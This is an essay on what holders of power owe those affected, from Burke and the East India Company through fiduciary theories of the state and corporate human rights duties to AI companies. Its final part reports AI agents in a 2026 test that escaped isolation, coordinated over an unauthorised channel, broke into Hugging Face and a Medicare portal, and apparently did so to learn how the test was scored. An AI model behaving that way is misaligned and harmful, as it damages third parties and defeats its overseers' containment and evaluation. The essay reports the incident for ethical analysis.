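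The last step of Burke's argument is the weakest, because he wanted the Company to account to Parliament, for which nobody in Bengal could vote. He called the bill a Magna Carta for India, but the people it was supposed to protect had not negotiated it. He complained that Englishmen who were almost boys governed there "without society, and without sympathy with the natives", and his remedy was better supervision from London.

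Burke saw this problem in other people, such as Warren Hastings, the Company's governor-general, who had demanded an enormous fine from Chait Singh, the ruler of Benares. Hastings conceded that some might think him unjust but asked them to consider his motive, which was to save the Company from ruin. Burke replied that Hastings had made no formal charge, called no witnesses, and decided Chait Singh's guilt in his own mind. A trustee's good intentions were no substitute for an account that someone else could check, and the people of India could have made the same objection to Parliament.

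The Commons passed the bill, but the Lords rejected it after George III let them know he opposed it, and Fox's government fell. An Act of 1784 set up a board in London to supervise the Company instead. Burke later led the impeachment of Hastings, but the Lords acquitted him in 1795. The Company went on governing until 1858.

### The state as a fiduciary

Cicero compared government to a trustee's office in the first century BC. Legal scholars have recently revived the comparison, partly because few people have agreed to the governments they live under. In *Sovereignty's Promise* (2012), Fox-Decent asks what could entitle a state to direct people who have not consented to it. He and Evan Criddle have since developed an answer for international law, most fully in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016).

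Criddle and Fox-Decent (2009), in *A Fiduciary Theory of Jus Cogens*, give three conditions for a fiduciary relationship:

1. One party has discretionary power over another's legal or practical interests.
2. The power is for limited purposes, on others' behalf, and within an institution such as a family or a corporation.
3. The other party cannot exercise that power herself, either in fact or in law.

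A government easily meets the first and third conditions. It decides how long a burglar goes to prison, and his victim may not decide this herself. The second condition is more troublesome because it already assumes that the holder has the power for other people's sake. The dam company does not meet it, because it holds its power over the hamlet's water for its owners. A warlord could likewise say that he holds power over his province for himself, so the theory needs a reason why he may not.

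Criddle and Fox-Decent take their reason from Kant. He argued that parents bring a person into the world without her consent, and that because she cannot survive alone, she can place them under a duty to look after her. Sen had deliberately set birth aside, but Kant relies on it. The state did not create its subjects, so the argument cannot carry over unchanged. Criddle and Fox-Decent therefore ground the ruler's duty in the dignity of persons and hold that the ruler's power triggers that duty. They argue that if a ruler could set the terms of the relationship alone, it would not be a relationship governed by law between people who count.

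The state's duty also arises from something the state does. In *The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights*, Fox-Decent and Criddle (2009) trace the duty to the state's "assumption of irresistible sovereign powers" and hold that the state owes it to noncitizens under its power as well as to citizens. A state that forbids private armies and private courts leaves people with nobody else to protect them, much as the company does when its guard turns away the passing engineer.

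Fox-Decent and Criddle (2018), in *The Internal Morality of International Law*, judge a public act's legitimacy by whether people could understand it as taken in the name, or on behalf, of everyone subject to it. Nobody could understand slavery or torture as something a state does on behalf of the slave or the prisoner, so no emergency can justify either. Corruption also fails the test, because officials use public power for themselves. A law requiring health warnings on cigarette packets restricts what tobacco firms may print, but Fox-Decent and Criddle think it can pass, since the state can justify it publicly to everyone, including the firms.

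Fox-Decent and Criddle conclude from the test that states may hold their territory only if they join in protecting people who have fled their own countries. States divide nearly all the world's habitable land between them. If every state could turn a refugee away, she would be trespassing wherever she stood, and nobody could claim that states had divided the land on her behalf.

They also draw on the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, whose argument again rests on reciprocity. He argued that a government has to make rules that people can follow, so the rules must, for example, be public, clear and reasonably stable, and must not apply retroactively. In return, citizens have a duty to obey. If the government completely abandons its side, nothing is left to support that duty. As in Hobbes, however, the exchange explains what subjects owe rather than what rulers owe. Jailers still have a duty not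 to torture a prisoner who has broken every law in the country.

Fox-Decent and Criddle press this point against Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope, two international lawyers who follow Fuller. Brunnée and Toope concluded, with evident discomfort, that the ban on torture is not binding international law because states' conduct differs so much from what the ban requires. Fox-Decent and Criddle reply that the ban exists for the benefit of the people under a state's power, not for the benefit of states, so one government's use of torture does not excuse another's.

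Ethan Leib and Stephen Galoob object that a real fiduciary must also, when deliberating, give weight to the beneficiary's interests for their own sake, and that international law does not examine what officials think. Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that the test is the public justification an official gives, whatever her private motives. This would make Sen's duty to consider easier to check, because a court can ask the dam manager for written reasons and send them back if they do not mention the wells.

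Davis (2018), in *The Private Law State*, doubts that the fiduciary idea can settle what states owe. The more of its detailed rules we borrow from private law, the worse they fit a government, but the general idea alone leaves the hard questions open. Company directors usually owe fiduciary duties to their shareholders, not to everyone their decisions affect, so a fiduciary state could be loyal to its own citizens and still turn refugees away. Davis also points out that owners have power over other people and may generally use it for themselves, and private law gives us no way to decide whether a state is more like a trustee or a landowner.

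Suppose a government wants to flood a valley where 300 farmers live so that a city can have clean water. Perhaps it could do this on the farmers' behalf if they had a hearing and good land elsewhere, but the concept of a fiduciary does not settle how good the land has to be. Fox-Decent and Criddle answer that they never relied on the bare concept. They rely on two principles, that nobody may use a person merely as a means and that nobody may subject a person to another's arbitrary will. This answer is fair, but it concedes much of what Davis says, because the argument then depends on the moral principles, and "fiduciary" names the kind of relationship they apply to.

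Other lawyers are more critical. *Against Fiduciary Constitutionalism* calls using fiduciary ideas to interpret the United States Constitution "bad fiduciary law and bad constitutional law". Balkinization's *Fiduciary Creep* (2020) describes how widely scholars now apply these ideas, including to jurors, friends and internet law.

### Trustees who kept the power

A worse problem than vagueness is that calling himself a trustee gives a ruler a reason to go on believing that his subjects are incapable, since a trustee has power because the beneficiary cannot or may not use it. It also lets him flatter himself that keeping power is a sacrifice he makes for them.

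European empires used it in just this way. According to Davis, colonial states claimed authority over Indigenous lands as trustees who would bring civilisation to the inhabitants, and in that role refused to recognise the inhabitants' property and self-government. The Covenant of the League of Nations (1919) used similar language about territories taken from Germany and the Ottoman Empire, describing their inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves" and their well-being as "a sacred trust of civilisation". The governing powers had to report to a commission in Geneva. Inhabitants could petition the commission, but only through the government they were complaining about.

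The United States government still manages property on behalf of American Indian nations. When the Jicarilla Apache Nation sued the government for mismanaging the nation's property, the Supreme Court declined to use ordinary trust law to make the government disclose information about its management. As Davis explains, the Court reasoned that the government had public responsibilities that a private trustee does not.

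A defender of duties of power can say that these rulers were bad trustees. Many were, and trusteeship is a good standard for condemning governors who stole. But a governor who steals nothing, keeps taxes low, builds hospitals and listens politely may have given his subjects everything that a duty to benefit them requires, and they may still want him to leave. Davis makes a similar point about Indigenous peoples, who ask to make their own laws, and not only for the state to act on their behalf when it makes them. Fox-Decent and Criddle concede that a state which acquired its authority by conquest or colonial annexation may lack legitimacy even if it now passes their test.

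In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit explains what is wrong with the good governor. He considers a slave whose kindly master never interferes with what he does. The slave can spend every day as he likes, but only because his master lets him. If the master's temper changed, the slave could do nothing about it, so he has to watch for signs of a change and be careful to please. Pettit thinks this domination is enough to make the slave unfree, however well his master treats him.

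Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have objected that a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere. On their view, a slave whose master will almost certainly leave him alone is in most respects nearly as free as anyone else. Pettit replies that the slave could then make himself freer by flattering his master, since flattery makes interference less likely. This seems a good answer, because someone who must keep charming his master to stay free has little freedom, even if the charm reliably works.

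### Whether the powerful must accept control

If Pettit is right, a ruler who owes people their freedom must let them control his power over them. Not every duty that comes with power requires such control. A walker who pulls a child out of a pond does not need to put herself under supervision first, because her power over the child lasts about a minute. The case for control is much stronger when the power continues, as it does for a government or for a company that holds back water above a village for years.

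People who reject Pettit's account of freedom can still accept another, practical argument. A ruler who decides for himself whether he has done his duty is judging his own case, as Hastings did. If power distorts people's sense of fairness, as Lois and Riedl's experiments suggest, he may sincerely believe he has done his duty when he has not.

People can control those who hold power over them without making each decision themselves. If the villagers had to vote during a storm on whether to open the gates, they could drown before the vote was finished. They could instead have the right to see the gate records, complain to an engineer the company does not employ, and have a careless manager dismissed. Affected groups should not each have a veto, because the village could then block every release of water to the hamlet. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argues that a state does not dominate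 its citizens if they share equally in controlling it, which still allows any one of them to lose a vote.

Babies and foxes cannot share in control. The best we can do is to have someone else watch the person in charge, as a court or a social worker watches parents, and that overseer will need watching too. But this is a reason to use guardians only for those who cannot speak for themselves. Colonial trustees said they were preparing their subjects for self-government, and then decided for themselves when the subjects were ready. In 1960 the United Nations General Assembly declared that lack of preparation should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence.

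Reciprocity may seem to give the weak stronger grounds for complaint. A customer who has not received what she paid for need not appeal to anyone's kindness. She has also helped to decide what she is owed, whereas a beneficiary may get only what her trustee thinks is good for her. This advantage is part of what Rasmussen and Den Uyl meant by calling the duties of mutual benefit "open". Those who pay can also sometimes refuse to pay. English parliaments won much of their control over kings by withholding taxes.

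But the hamlet's children can take their trustee to court although they have never paid her anything. To demand redress rather than beg for it, a person needs a right of her own and somewhere independent to take her complaint, and neither has to be bought. If having a say depended on payment, people with nothing to pay would have none. Payment doesn't guarantee a say either. Much of the Company's £7 million a year came from people who farmed the land in India. They were paying for their government, but they could not safely stop, and paying gave them no say in it.

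## Companies' duties to people who are not their customers

Burke could hold the East India Company to the standards of a government because it had become one. The dam company collects no taxes and has no army, and the hamlet has never bought anything from it. Writers on business have disagreed since the 1950s about whether a company owes people like the hamlet's residents anything beyond obeying the law. The question later divided the United Nations, where the dispute was largely about whether a company's duties can rest on its power.

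### Davis and Friedman

The management scholar Keith Davis brought the power view into business ethics in "Can Business Afford to Ignore Social Responsibilities?" (1960). He argued that businessmen's social responsibilities should be proportional to their social power. By this standard, a firm that can empty a town by closing its factory has greater responsibilities than a local barber.

Davis added a warning, which he and Robert Blomstrom later called the iron law of responsibility. In the version in the University of Pittsburgh's *The Law of Long-Run Self-Interest, or the Iron Law of Responsibility*, people who do not use power in a way society considers responsible "will tend to lose it". "Long-run self-interest" is the right name for this, because the warning gives a manager a motive for treating people well but does not show that he owes them good treatment.

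The iron law also helps only people whom society cares about and can defend. If the hamlet's wells run dry and nobody in the town minds, the company can keep its sluice shut for decades without losing any power. Davis's claim about proportion would still apply to the hamlet, but the iron law gives us no reason to believe that claim. Proportion alone also does not establish what a company is responsible for, because a rule that doubles a responsibility when power doubles has to start with some responsibility.

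In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman argued that managers should not take on such responsibilities. They work for the company's owners and should run it as the owners wish, which usually means making as much money as possible. If the dam's manager sends the hamlet water that would have earned the company £2,000, the manager is, in Friedman's words, quoted in *Corporate Social Responsibility*, "imposing taxes" on the owners and "deciding how the tax proceeds shall be spent". Governments also do this, but unlike the manager, they are elected and can be removed by voters.

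Friedman still leaves the manager with some duties to strangers. In a passage reproduced by DBx (2019) in *Quotation of the Day*, he limits the pursuit of profit by the basic rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom". Elrick and Thies point out that his original sentence, from a 1962 book, also contains limits that the famous headline leaves out. The manager may not flood the village to save his turbines if law or custom forbids it. Friedman would let him pay for a clinic there if healthier neighbours made better workers, but thought it hypocritical to call this social responsibility. He therefore had no reason to disagree with the iron law, which is advice about long-run profit.

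Friedman's argument works well against a manager who gives the company's money to an opera house. The owners can give to the opera themselves, and some may prefer to spend the money on something else. The argument works less well for the sluice, because no shareholder can open it by giving money. If the owners have a duty to let the water through, a manager who opens the sluice carries out that duty and takes nothing they were entitled to keep. A chauffeur who drives past a man bleeding at the roadside cannot excuse himself by saying that his employer pays him to drive. Friedman could reply that the owners have no such duty, but he would need a different argument for that, because whether they have the duty does not depend on who elected the manager.

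### Donaldson's social contract for business

Friedman based a manager's duties on the manager's agreement with the owners. In *Corporations and Morality* (1982), the philosopher Thomas Donaldson based the company's own duties on an imagined agreement with society. Companies can own land, hire people and sign contracts only because society recognises them and lets them use its resources. Donaldson asks what people who all worked alone would demand before allowing productive organisations to exist.

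As consumers, they would want cheaper goods and steadier supplies, and as workers they would want higher incomes. They would also expect drawbacks, such as pollution, monotonous work and the misuse of political influence. Donaldson thinks they would therefore agree only if companies made consumers and workers better off overall, kept the drawbacks small, and did not violate minimum standards of justice.

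This is a form of fair return, since companies owe society something for letting them exist. A company could therefore satisfy every customer and still break its contract with society. The villagers have bought nothing, but they belong to the society that lets the company hold back their river.

The theory is harder to apply to people who have not given the company even this permission. If a national border ran between the dam and the hamlet, the hamlet's people would belong to a society that had never licensed the company, so the company would owe them nothing in return for a licence. The same problem arises where no licence is needed. A woman who inherited the dam and ran it alone would have no corporate charter and no employees, but she would have the same duty not to flood the hamlet.

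Donaldson can appeal to his minimum standards of justice in both cases, but those standards do not come from the contract and would protect the village without it. An abstract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Corporations & human rights obligations* mentions contract arguments like his and the argument that multinational companies must respect basic human rights because they are agents. The argument from agency also covers the woman with the dam, since she too can decide what to do and do it.

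### The draft Norms and the sphere of influence

In 2000 the United Nations started the Global Compact, a voluntary scheme in which companies promise to follow principles on human rights, labour and the environment within their "sphere of influence". Its designers drew the sphere as a set of concentric circles, with employees in the innermost, followed by suppliers, the marketplace, the community and governments. The further out a group was, the less influence the company supposedly had over it, and the less responsibility for it.

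Three years later, a group of human rights experts at the United Nations tried to turn this view into law. Their draft *Norms on the Responsibilities of Transnational Corporations and Other Business Enterprises* (2003) left states with the primary responsibility for human rights, but also obliged companies, within their "spheres of activity and influence", to respect, protect and promote those rights and secure their fulfilment. The draft required companies to consider the interests of neighbouring communities, so a company could have duties to people who had never dealt with it.

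David Weissbrodt, the draft's main author, and Kruger (2003) explained its reasoning in *Norms on the Responsibilities of Transnational Corporations and Other Business Enterprises*. They argued that larger companies usually have more influence and so have greater responsibility for promoting and protecting human rights. Their argument follows Davis's principle but omits his warning about losing power.

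The International Organisation of Employers objected that the draft would undermine both human rights and the legitimate interests of private businesses. In 2004 the Commission on Human Rights, to which the experts reported, declared that it had not asked for the document and that the document had no legal standing. The following year it asked the Secretary-General to appoint someone to clarify companies' responsibilities. According to *The UN Human Rights Norms for Corporations*, 49 states voted for this resolution and three against. The United States and Australia opposed it on similar grounds, while South Africa thought it did too little.

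The Secretary-General appointed John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist and the main drafter of the Global Compact. Ruggie spent much of the next six years persuading people to stop using the Compact's best-known phrase as a test of responsibility.

### Ruggie's case against capacity

In *Clarifying the Concepts of "Sphere of influence" and "Complicity"*, Ruggie (2008) argues that the circles combine two meanings of "influence". One is impact, the harm that a company's own activities or relationships cause. The other is leverage, a company's ability to change the conduct of others who are causing harm or could prevent it. The dam company has an impact on the village when it opens the gates. If it buys cement from a quarry that locks its workers in at night, it may have leverage over the quarry's owner.

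The circles can also put people in the wrong place. The village would be far from the centre, with the rest of the community, although its people have more to fear from the dam than anyone in the company's offices does. Ruggie's own example is an internet company whose breach of privacy endangers users on the other side of the world.

He accepted that a company is responsible for its impact, but he rejected leverage as a general basis for responsibility because it would require assuming that "can implies ought". Philosophers usually accept only the reverse, that nobody ought to do what she cannot do. If the ability to influence others were enough, a company would be responsible for the harm done by every firm, council or ministry that might listen to it, even when the company had no part in that harm.

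In *Protect, Respect and Remedy*, his April 2008 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Ruggie added that companies are "specialized economic organs" whose responsibilities should not copy those of states. He also feared that governments would exploit a rule based on influence. Suppose a council spends £50,000 a year on a clinic for the hamlet, then closes it because the dam company could afford to run it. If ability decides who is responsible, the company must take over the clinic, and the council has an incentive to close the school too.

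In his April 2010 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Ruggie warned that if companies' duties depended on their capacity, a large, profitable company in a small, poor country might take over more and more of the work of government. The company would lack democratic legitimacy, and the state would lose its incentive to learn to do the work itself. Ruggie made an exception for natural disasters and public health emergencies, when there may be compelling reasons for anyone who can help to do so temporarily.

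These objections refute the claim that power is enough by itself to create an obligation, but neither Sen's argument nor the selection reading depends on that claim. The selection reading also covers the case of the council that closes its clinic. On this reading everyone already has the duty, so although the company may have to keep the patients alive this winter, the council still has its own duty and should reimburse the company.

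The worry about legitimacy is more serious, because repayment would not solve it. A company that runs the clinic, the school and the water supply has far more power over the hamlet than it had when it only owned a sluice, and its help can leave people more dependent on a company they cannot vote out. That seems a good reason for the company to help without taking charge, such as by paying towards a clinic that the council runs, but it is no reason to keep the sluice shut.

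Ruggie's account of why companies have a responsibility to respect human rights is less satisfactory than his criticism. In the April 2008 report, he says that social expectations define this responsibility, as part of a company's social licence to operate. Companies that ignore it face "the courts of public opinion". This explains why a company might comply, much as Davis's iron law does. But a company that flooded an unpopular village would wrong the villagers even if the public expected nothing better of it. Ruggie needed a standard that both governments and companies would accept, so he may have been wise not to tie it to any particular moral theory.

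### What the Guiding Principles require

The Human Rights Council endorsed the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* in June 2011, unanimously according to Shift's *About This Interactive Version*. The principles are not a treaty and do not bind companies by themselves. They apply to every company, whatever its size. They distinguish harm that a company causes, harm it contributes to, and harm directly linked to its operations, products or services through a business relationship.

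| Situation | What the Guiding Principles ask of the dam company |
|---|---|
| It opens the gates at the wrong time and floods the village | Stop, and put right the damage |
| It presses a quarry for cement so cheap and so fast that the quarry makes its workers stay all night | Stop pressing, and use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm |
| A quarry that supplies it locks its workers in for reasons of its own | Use its leverage, try to gain more if it has none, and consider buying elsewhere if that fails |
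| A quarry it has never dealt with does the same | Nothing, although it may choose to help |
| The hamlet's wells run dry in a drought | Nothing, although it may choose to help |

Leverage therefore affects what a company must do about a harm but does not bring the harm within its responsibility. The legal scholar Stepan Wood disputes this reading in *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility* (2012). He argues that in the third situation the company has contributed nothing to the harm, so its responsibility can come only from its ability to influence the quarry. He concludes that Ruggie reintroduced a modest form of leverage-based responsibility.

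But if the company has no influence over the quarry, it must still try to gain some and, if it cannot, consider ending the relationship. Its responsibility therefore cannot depend entirely on influence. The business link seems to matter more, perhaps because the company benefits from the cement and its money helps to keep the quarry open. If so, the duty is closer to a duty not to take part in wrongdoing than to a duty that comes from having power.

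The idea that influence brings responsibility persisted outside the Human Rights Council. The International Organization for Standardization, which publishes voluntary standards for industry, was then drafting a guide to social responsibility called ISO 26000. Wood recounts that a 2009 draft said greater leverage generally brings greater responsibility. Ruggie wrote to complain, and the drafters rewrote the main passages. But a passage on labour practices in the published guide still says that "a high level of influence" can be expected to bring a high level of responsibility to use it.

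### Wood and Wettstein on duties from power

Wood agrees with Ruggie that ability alone is not enough to create a duty. He borrows several arguments from the philosopher Tom Sorell, who points out that if duties rose and fell with wealth, a small firm with thin profits could neglect its workers' safety without blame, and a huge firm could lose its human rights obligations in a bad year. Wood's own example is a prosperous Canadian company with no business in Cambodia, which would have to help Cambodian children if ability were enough.

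He thinks leverage can nevertheless be one source of a duty when four conditions hold:

1. The company has a morally significant connection with the people whose rights are at stake, with whoever threatens those rights, or with the interest under threat.
2. The company can make an appreciable difference, alone or together with others.
3. It can do so at a modest cost.
4. The threat to human rights is substantial.

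Wood derived these conditions from the duty to rescue. A stranger has that duty only when the danger is urgent and she can help with little burden to herself, because otherwise everybody would owe everything to everybody. A company with an existing connection is not a stranger, so Wood thinks we can ask it to bear a somewhat greater burden and to act against less urgent threats. Each condition is a matter of degree, and the closer the connection, the more the company must be prepared to do.

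Wood gives an example in which a Nigerian court sentences a young woman to death by stoning. A Norwegian oil company operates elsewhere in Nigeria but has no connection with her, the case, or the state where the court sits. Wood thinks the company has no duty to protest. He thinks it would have a duty to use its influence if security forces threatened one of its long-standing employees over his politics, even if the dispute had nothing to do with oil.

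The duty is to make a reasonable effort, which need not succeed. Wood also thinks this kind of duty can never require a company to put itself out of business, because its cost has to be modest. The duty to stop causing harm has no such limit. If the dam company could not run its turbines without repeatedly flooding the village, it would have to shut them down.

This theory avoids much of what Ruggie feared, since a company with no particular connection to a country does not have to act as its government. But it is less clear why the connection matters. Someone who has done business in a valley for years is more likely than a visitor to know what is happening there and to be able to influence the people responsible. If this is the whole explanation, the connection only shows who is best placed to act, which is also consistent with the selection reading. Wood wants the connection itself to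 create obligations, as a friendship or a family tie does. That is plausible for a company's workers, whose labour it has used, but much less so for people who merely live nearby.

The hamlet is a hard case for Wood too. His theory mainly concerns influence over other people, and nobody is violating the hamlet's rights by causing a drought. He argues, following Sorell, that companies have the same duty to rescue as individuals, and that duty would apply if the hamlet's wells were going to be empty within a week. If the hamlet were just getting a little poorer each year, the company would owe it something under his theory only if owning the canal counted as a close enough connection.

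The business ethicist Florian Wettstein relies more directly on power. In "The Duty to Protect" (2010), he argues that some multinational companies have acquired political authority, and with it political responsibilities that include helping to protect human rights. When such a company stays silent about a government's abuses, people may take its silence as approval. Wettstein calls this silent complicity. A familiar example is the case of the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other Ogoni activists, whom Nigeria's military government executed in 1995. Shell had produced oil in their region, where Saro-Wiwa had campaigned against the pollution, and critics said the company should have done far more to save the activists.

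A sceptic can object that the argument is circular. A tourist who says nothing about the executions is not complicit in them, so silence seems to be complicity only when someone already had a duty to speak. Complicity then cannot explain that duty. Wettstein can answer that the company's authority explains it, because a government that depends on a company's revenue can treat the company's silence as support, but could not treat a tourist's silence that way. This seems right, but it makes the duty depend on the effects of the silence, which brings it closer to the duty not to contribute to harm.

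A company that can change a court's verdict by telephoning a minister should make everyone uncomfortable. Ruggie's concern about legitimacy fully applies here, and the proper remedy may be to reduce the company's influence. But that would come too late for the prisoner facing execution. While the company still has influence, it can publicly ask the minister to stop the execution, and everyone can at least criticize a public request.

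### Information fiduciaries

The law professor Jack Balkin has proposed a stricter duty than Ruggie's or Wood's. In "Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment" (2016), he compares companies that collect personal data online with doctors and lawyers. A patient has to tell her doctor things he could use against her, and she can't easily check what he does with them. The law therefore gives him duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Balkin argues that online companies are in a similar position because they know a lot about their users, reveal little about themselves and invite their users' trust. He would still let them make money from data, but not by manipulating or betraying the people who supplied it.

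Users usually give their data in exchange for a service, which is a form of commercial reciprocity. But the exchange alone does not explain why a company would owe its users a duty of loyalty, since a greengrocer also trades with his customers and is allowed to put his own profit first. In Balkin's theory, the duty comes from the user's trust and her vulnerability to what the company knows.

Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised the proposal in "A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries" (2019). They argue that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and that a company funded by advertising earns more by collecting more data and keeping people on its site longer. If so, it cannot be loyal to its users without giving up much of what makes it profitable. They also fear that the flattering comparison with doctors would distract lawmakers from the companies' size and market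 power, problems that might require breaking the companies up or changing how they make money.

Balkin has replied that directors' duties to shareholders do not entitle them to break the law, so a statute that created duties to users would take priority. This answers the legal point about shareholders, but it does not show that a weak duty of loyalty would change much, or that companies would accept a strong one without resistance.

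The model is also limited for people who are not users. Suppose a woman has never joined a social network, but a friend uploads an address book that contains her telephone number and birthday. The network now has her details, although she entrusted it with nothing. Similarly, a doctor whose patient says that her husband drinks must keep this confidential for the patient's sake, but does not become the husband's doctor. Other outsiders, such as a shopkeeper whose windows are broken by a crowd that believed a false rumour online, may not appear in the data at all.

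We could extend the model by making vulnerability enough to create the duty, even without trust. But a fiduciary has to put someone's interests first, and the network cannot do that for both the user who spreads a rumour and the shopkeeper it concerns. Balkin's "The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data" (2017) gives businesses that use algorithms fiduciary duties to their clients and users, but only a public duty to everyone else. The public duty forbids them to shift the harms of their decisions onto other people. Balkin compares it to the law of nuisance, under which a factory may be liable for its smoke. Outsiders, like the village, are therefore owed protection from harm whether or not they supply data or anything else.

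### European due diligence law

The European Union has turned part of the Guiding Principles into law. Its due diligence directive, Directive (EU) 2024/1760, requires large companies to look for harm to human rights and the environment, and to prevent or end it. The directive covers companies' own operations, their subsidiaries and their "chain of activities", which includes suppliers and some businesses that transport, store or distribute their products. It generally does not cover what buyers do with those products.

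The directive entered into force on 25 July 2024, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and lawmakers have since delayed and narrowed it. In 2025 a "stop-the-clock" directive postponed some of its requirements, as A&O Shearman's *Omnibus I Directive Published In OJ* (2026) explains. Directive (EU) 2026/470 then changed the requirements. The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* describes the 2026 directive's purpose as simplifying companies' duties to make the EU more competitive.

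The original directive would eventually have applied to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €450 million. Sustainability Reports gives the new thresholds as more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. For non-EU companies, the test is turnover within the EU. Latham & Watkins' *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* (2026) reports that member states have until 26 July 2028 to put the changes into national law. Companies must comply a year later.

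Companies that remain covered must identify where in their operations and chain serious harm is most likely, and then examine those parts more closely. They no longer need to map everything in detail. Exten-Wright (2026), in *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*, notes that the changes also reduced liability and fines. The amended law removes the EU-wide rule on civil liability, so a victim's right to sue depends on national law, and it limits fines to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

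For much the same reason as in the Guiding Principles, a company has to act when its business, or its partners' business, harms or threatens to harm people, including those who have never bought from it or worked for it. These people can also complain directly to the company. Which measures are appropriate depends partly on how much influence the company has over a partner. The company must remedy harm it caused, alone or jointly, but may choose whether to remedy harm that only its partner caused.

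Company size now matters more in the directive than in the Guiding Principles. Lawmakers raised the directive's size thresholds to spare companies paperwork and expense, which explains the thresholds better than Davis's idea that responsibility should match power. A dam is no safer for people downstream because its owner has few employees. The dam company, with its profit of £1 million a year, would be far below the thresholds even if its valley were in the EU. It would have no duties to the village under the directive, but it would still have the same moral duty not to drown anyone.

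## What those who control powerful AI systems owe, and why

A company that trains a powerful AI model affects people who have very different relationships with it. A translator pays the company £20 a month, and a student uses the free version. A novelist wrote some of the model's training text, and a woman in Nairobi labelled examples for the company. A patient in a country hospital has never heard of the company, but its model can find flaws in the software that stores her records.

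The translator is like the town that buys electricity from the dam. The novelist and the woman in Nairobi are more like the households that clear the river. The patient is like the village when the company's systems endanger her, and like the hamlet when the company could merely help her. The company must not harm any of these people, but what else it owes them, and why, varies.

| | What the company gets from them | Further ground of duty | What it requires |
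|---|---|---|---|
| Paying users | Money | Contract | The service it sold them, on the terms it described |
| Unpaid users | Data and corrections, if they allow it | Fair return | A benefit in proportion to what they gave |
| People whose work trained the model | Labour or writing | Contract with hired workers, fair return to both | Decent pay for workers, and some return to writers |
| People with no dealings | Nothing | A general duty of aid, which falls on the company when it has the power to help | A warning or protection when they badly need it and it costs little |

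### Users who pay and users who do not

The translator's contract explains why the company must provide the service and why it may stop if she stops paying. Suppose she has used the model to translate a client's divorce papers. If she cancels, the company may close her account, but it still may not publish the papers. This duty outlasts her payments, so they cannot be its only basis. Balkin's comparison with doctors and lawyers explains it better, since she had to trust the company with something it could use against her.

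The student may also be giving the company something. Suppose it has 400 million unpaid users, and their corrections improve the model enough to bring in another £200 million a year. That is 50p per user a year, and the free service is probably worth far more than that to her, so fair return may require nothing more from the company.

Now suppose she switches off the setting that lets the company learn from her conversations, so that she gives it nothing. If the company's duties to her rested entirely on her data, it could start using the model to flatter her into buying things she does not need. Hardly anyone would accept this. The ban on manipulating her must rest on something other than exchange, and the rule against harm seems enough to justify it.

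### People whose work trained the model

In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Eva Buddeberg (2026) draws attention to annotators, the workers who prepare training data. She relies on *Feeding the Machine* (2024), a study by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant based on years of field research. Many annotators work in East Africa and South-East Asia, with very short contracts, long hours and constant surveillance. Their pay is at or below what they need to live on. The study also found harassment and child labour.

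An employer could fully honour an annotator's contract and still treat her like this. Buddeberg points out that workers almost anywhere in the world can take over the job, because it needs so little equipment. An annotator who asks for more therefore has almost nothing to bargain with. In Gauthier's theory, her share falls towards what she could get without the job. Fair return gives her a better claim, because it depends on what her work contributed as well as on how easily the company could replace her. But the complaint about child labour does not depend on what the child contributed, since a boy who labelled every picture wrongly would have the same complaint.

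Nobody hired the novelist or asked her permission to train on her books. Fair return can still apply to her, but the amount may be less than she hopes. Suppose the training text contains ten trillion words and her books contain one million of them, or one ten-millionth. If the company makes a profit of $10 billion and divides a tenth of it among writers in proportion to their words, she gets $100.

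She may have a larger complaint if readers now ask the model for stories in her style and her income falls from £20,000 a year to £12,000. A fair share of the company's gain would not make up for that loss. But a young writer who had learned from her books could cost her the same amount and owe her nothing. Whether the company's conduct is worse than the young writer's depends largely on whether it had a right to copy her books, much as the hamlet's complaint would change if the hamlet owned the water in the reservoir.

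Anyone who has posted a recipe or a film review may belong to this group, so fewer people have no dealings at all than it first appears. Those who have none include babies, people who have never written anything online and people not yet born.

### The break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by operating computers. Agents that should have been isolated broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack served mainly to find out how the test was scored.

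OpenAI agents also entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. People who depend on Medicare may never have used an OpenAI product, and they cannot protect themselves by switching to another AI company.

The agents themselves are poor candidates for blame. Buddeberg reports that most philosophers writing on the subject think AI systems cannot bear responsibility, because they lack qualities such as freedom and the ability to act for reasons. The people who built and ran the agents can bear responsibility, like the company with the cracked dam.

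The duty not to harm others explains most of what OpenAI owed here. OpenAI had to contain the agents before the test, stop them when they got out, tell the people affected and help repair the damage. Hugging Face would have had the same complaint even if it had never dealt with OpenAI, and so would an Australian patient whose records an agent had opened.

These cases therefore give the power view little support. A teenager with one laptop must not break into Medicare either, and OpenAI's greater power adds no new reason why breaking in is wrong. That power does affect what the duty requires, because the teenager can leave the portal alone, while a company running 1,200 agents needs to monitor them and have a reliable way to shut them down.

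### Helping against harm that others do

Suppose the model finds a flaw in the hospital's records software, which another firm wrote ten years ago and the AI company has nothing to do with. If the company says nothing and criminals use the flaw to shut the hospital down, the criminals have done the harm. Still, the company should have sent the hospital a warning, which would have taken somebody an hour. Like the woman at the bar who learns about the poisoned drink, the company knows enough to carry out a duty that everyone has.

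OpenAI's leaders may accept some of this. In *Our principles*, Sam Altman (2026) wrote that AI companies need to use their models quickly to help secure open-source software and critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI was "a much larger force in the world" than it had been a few years earlier.

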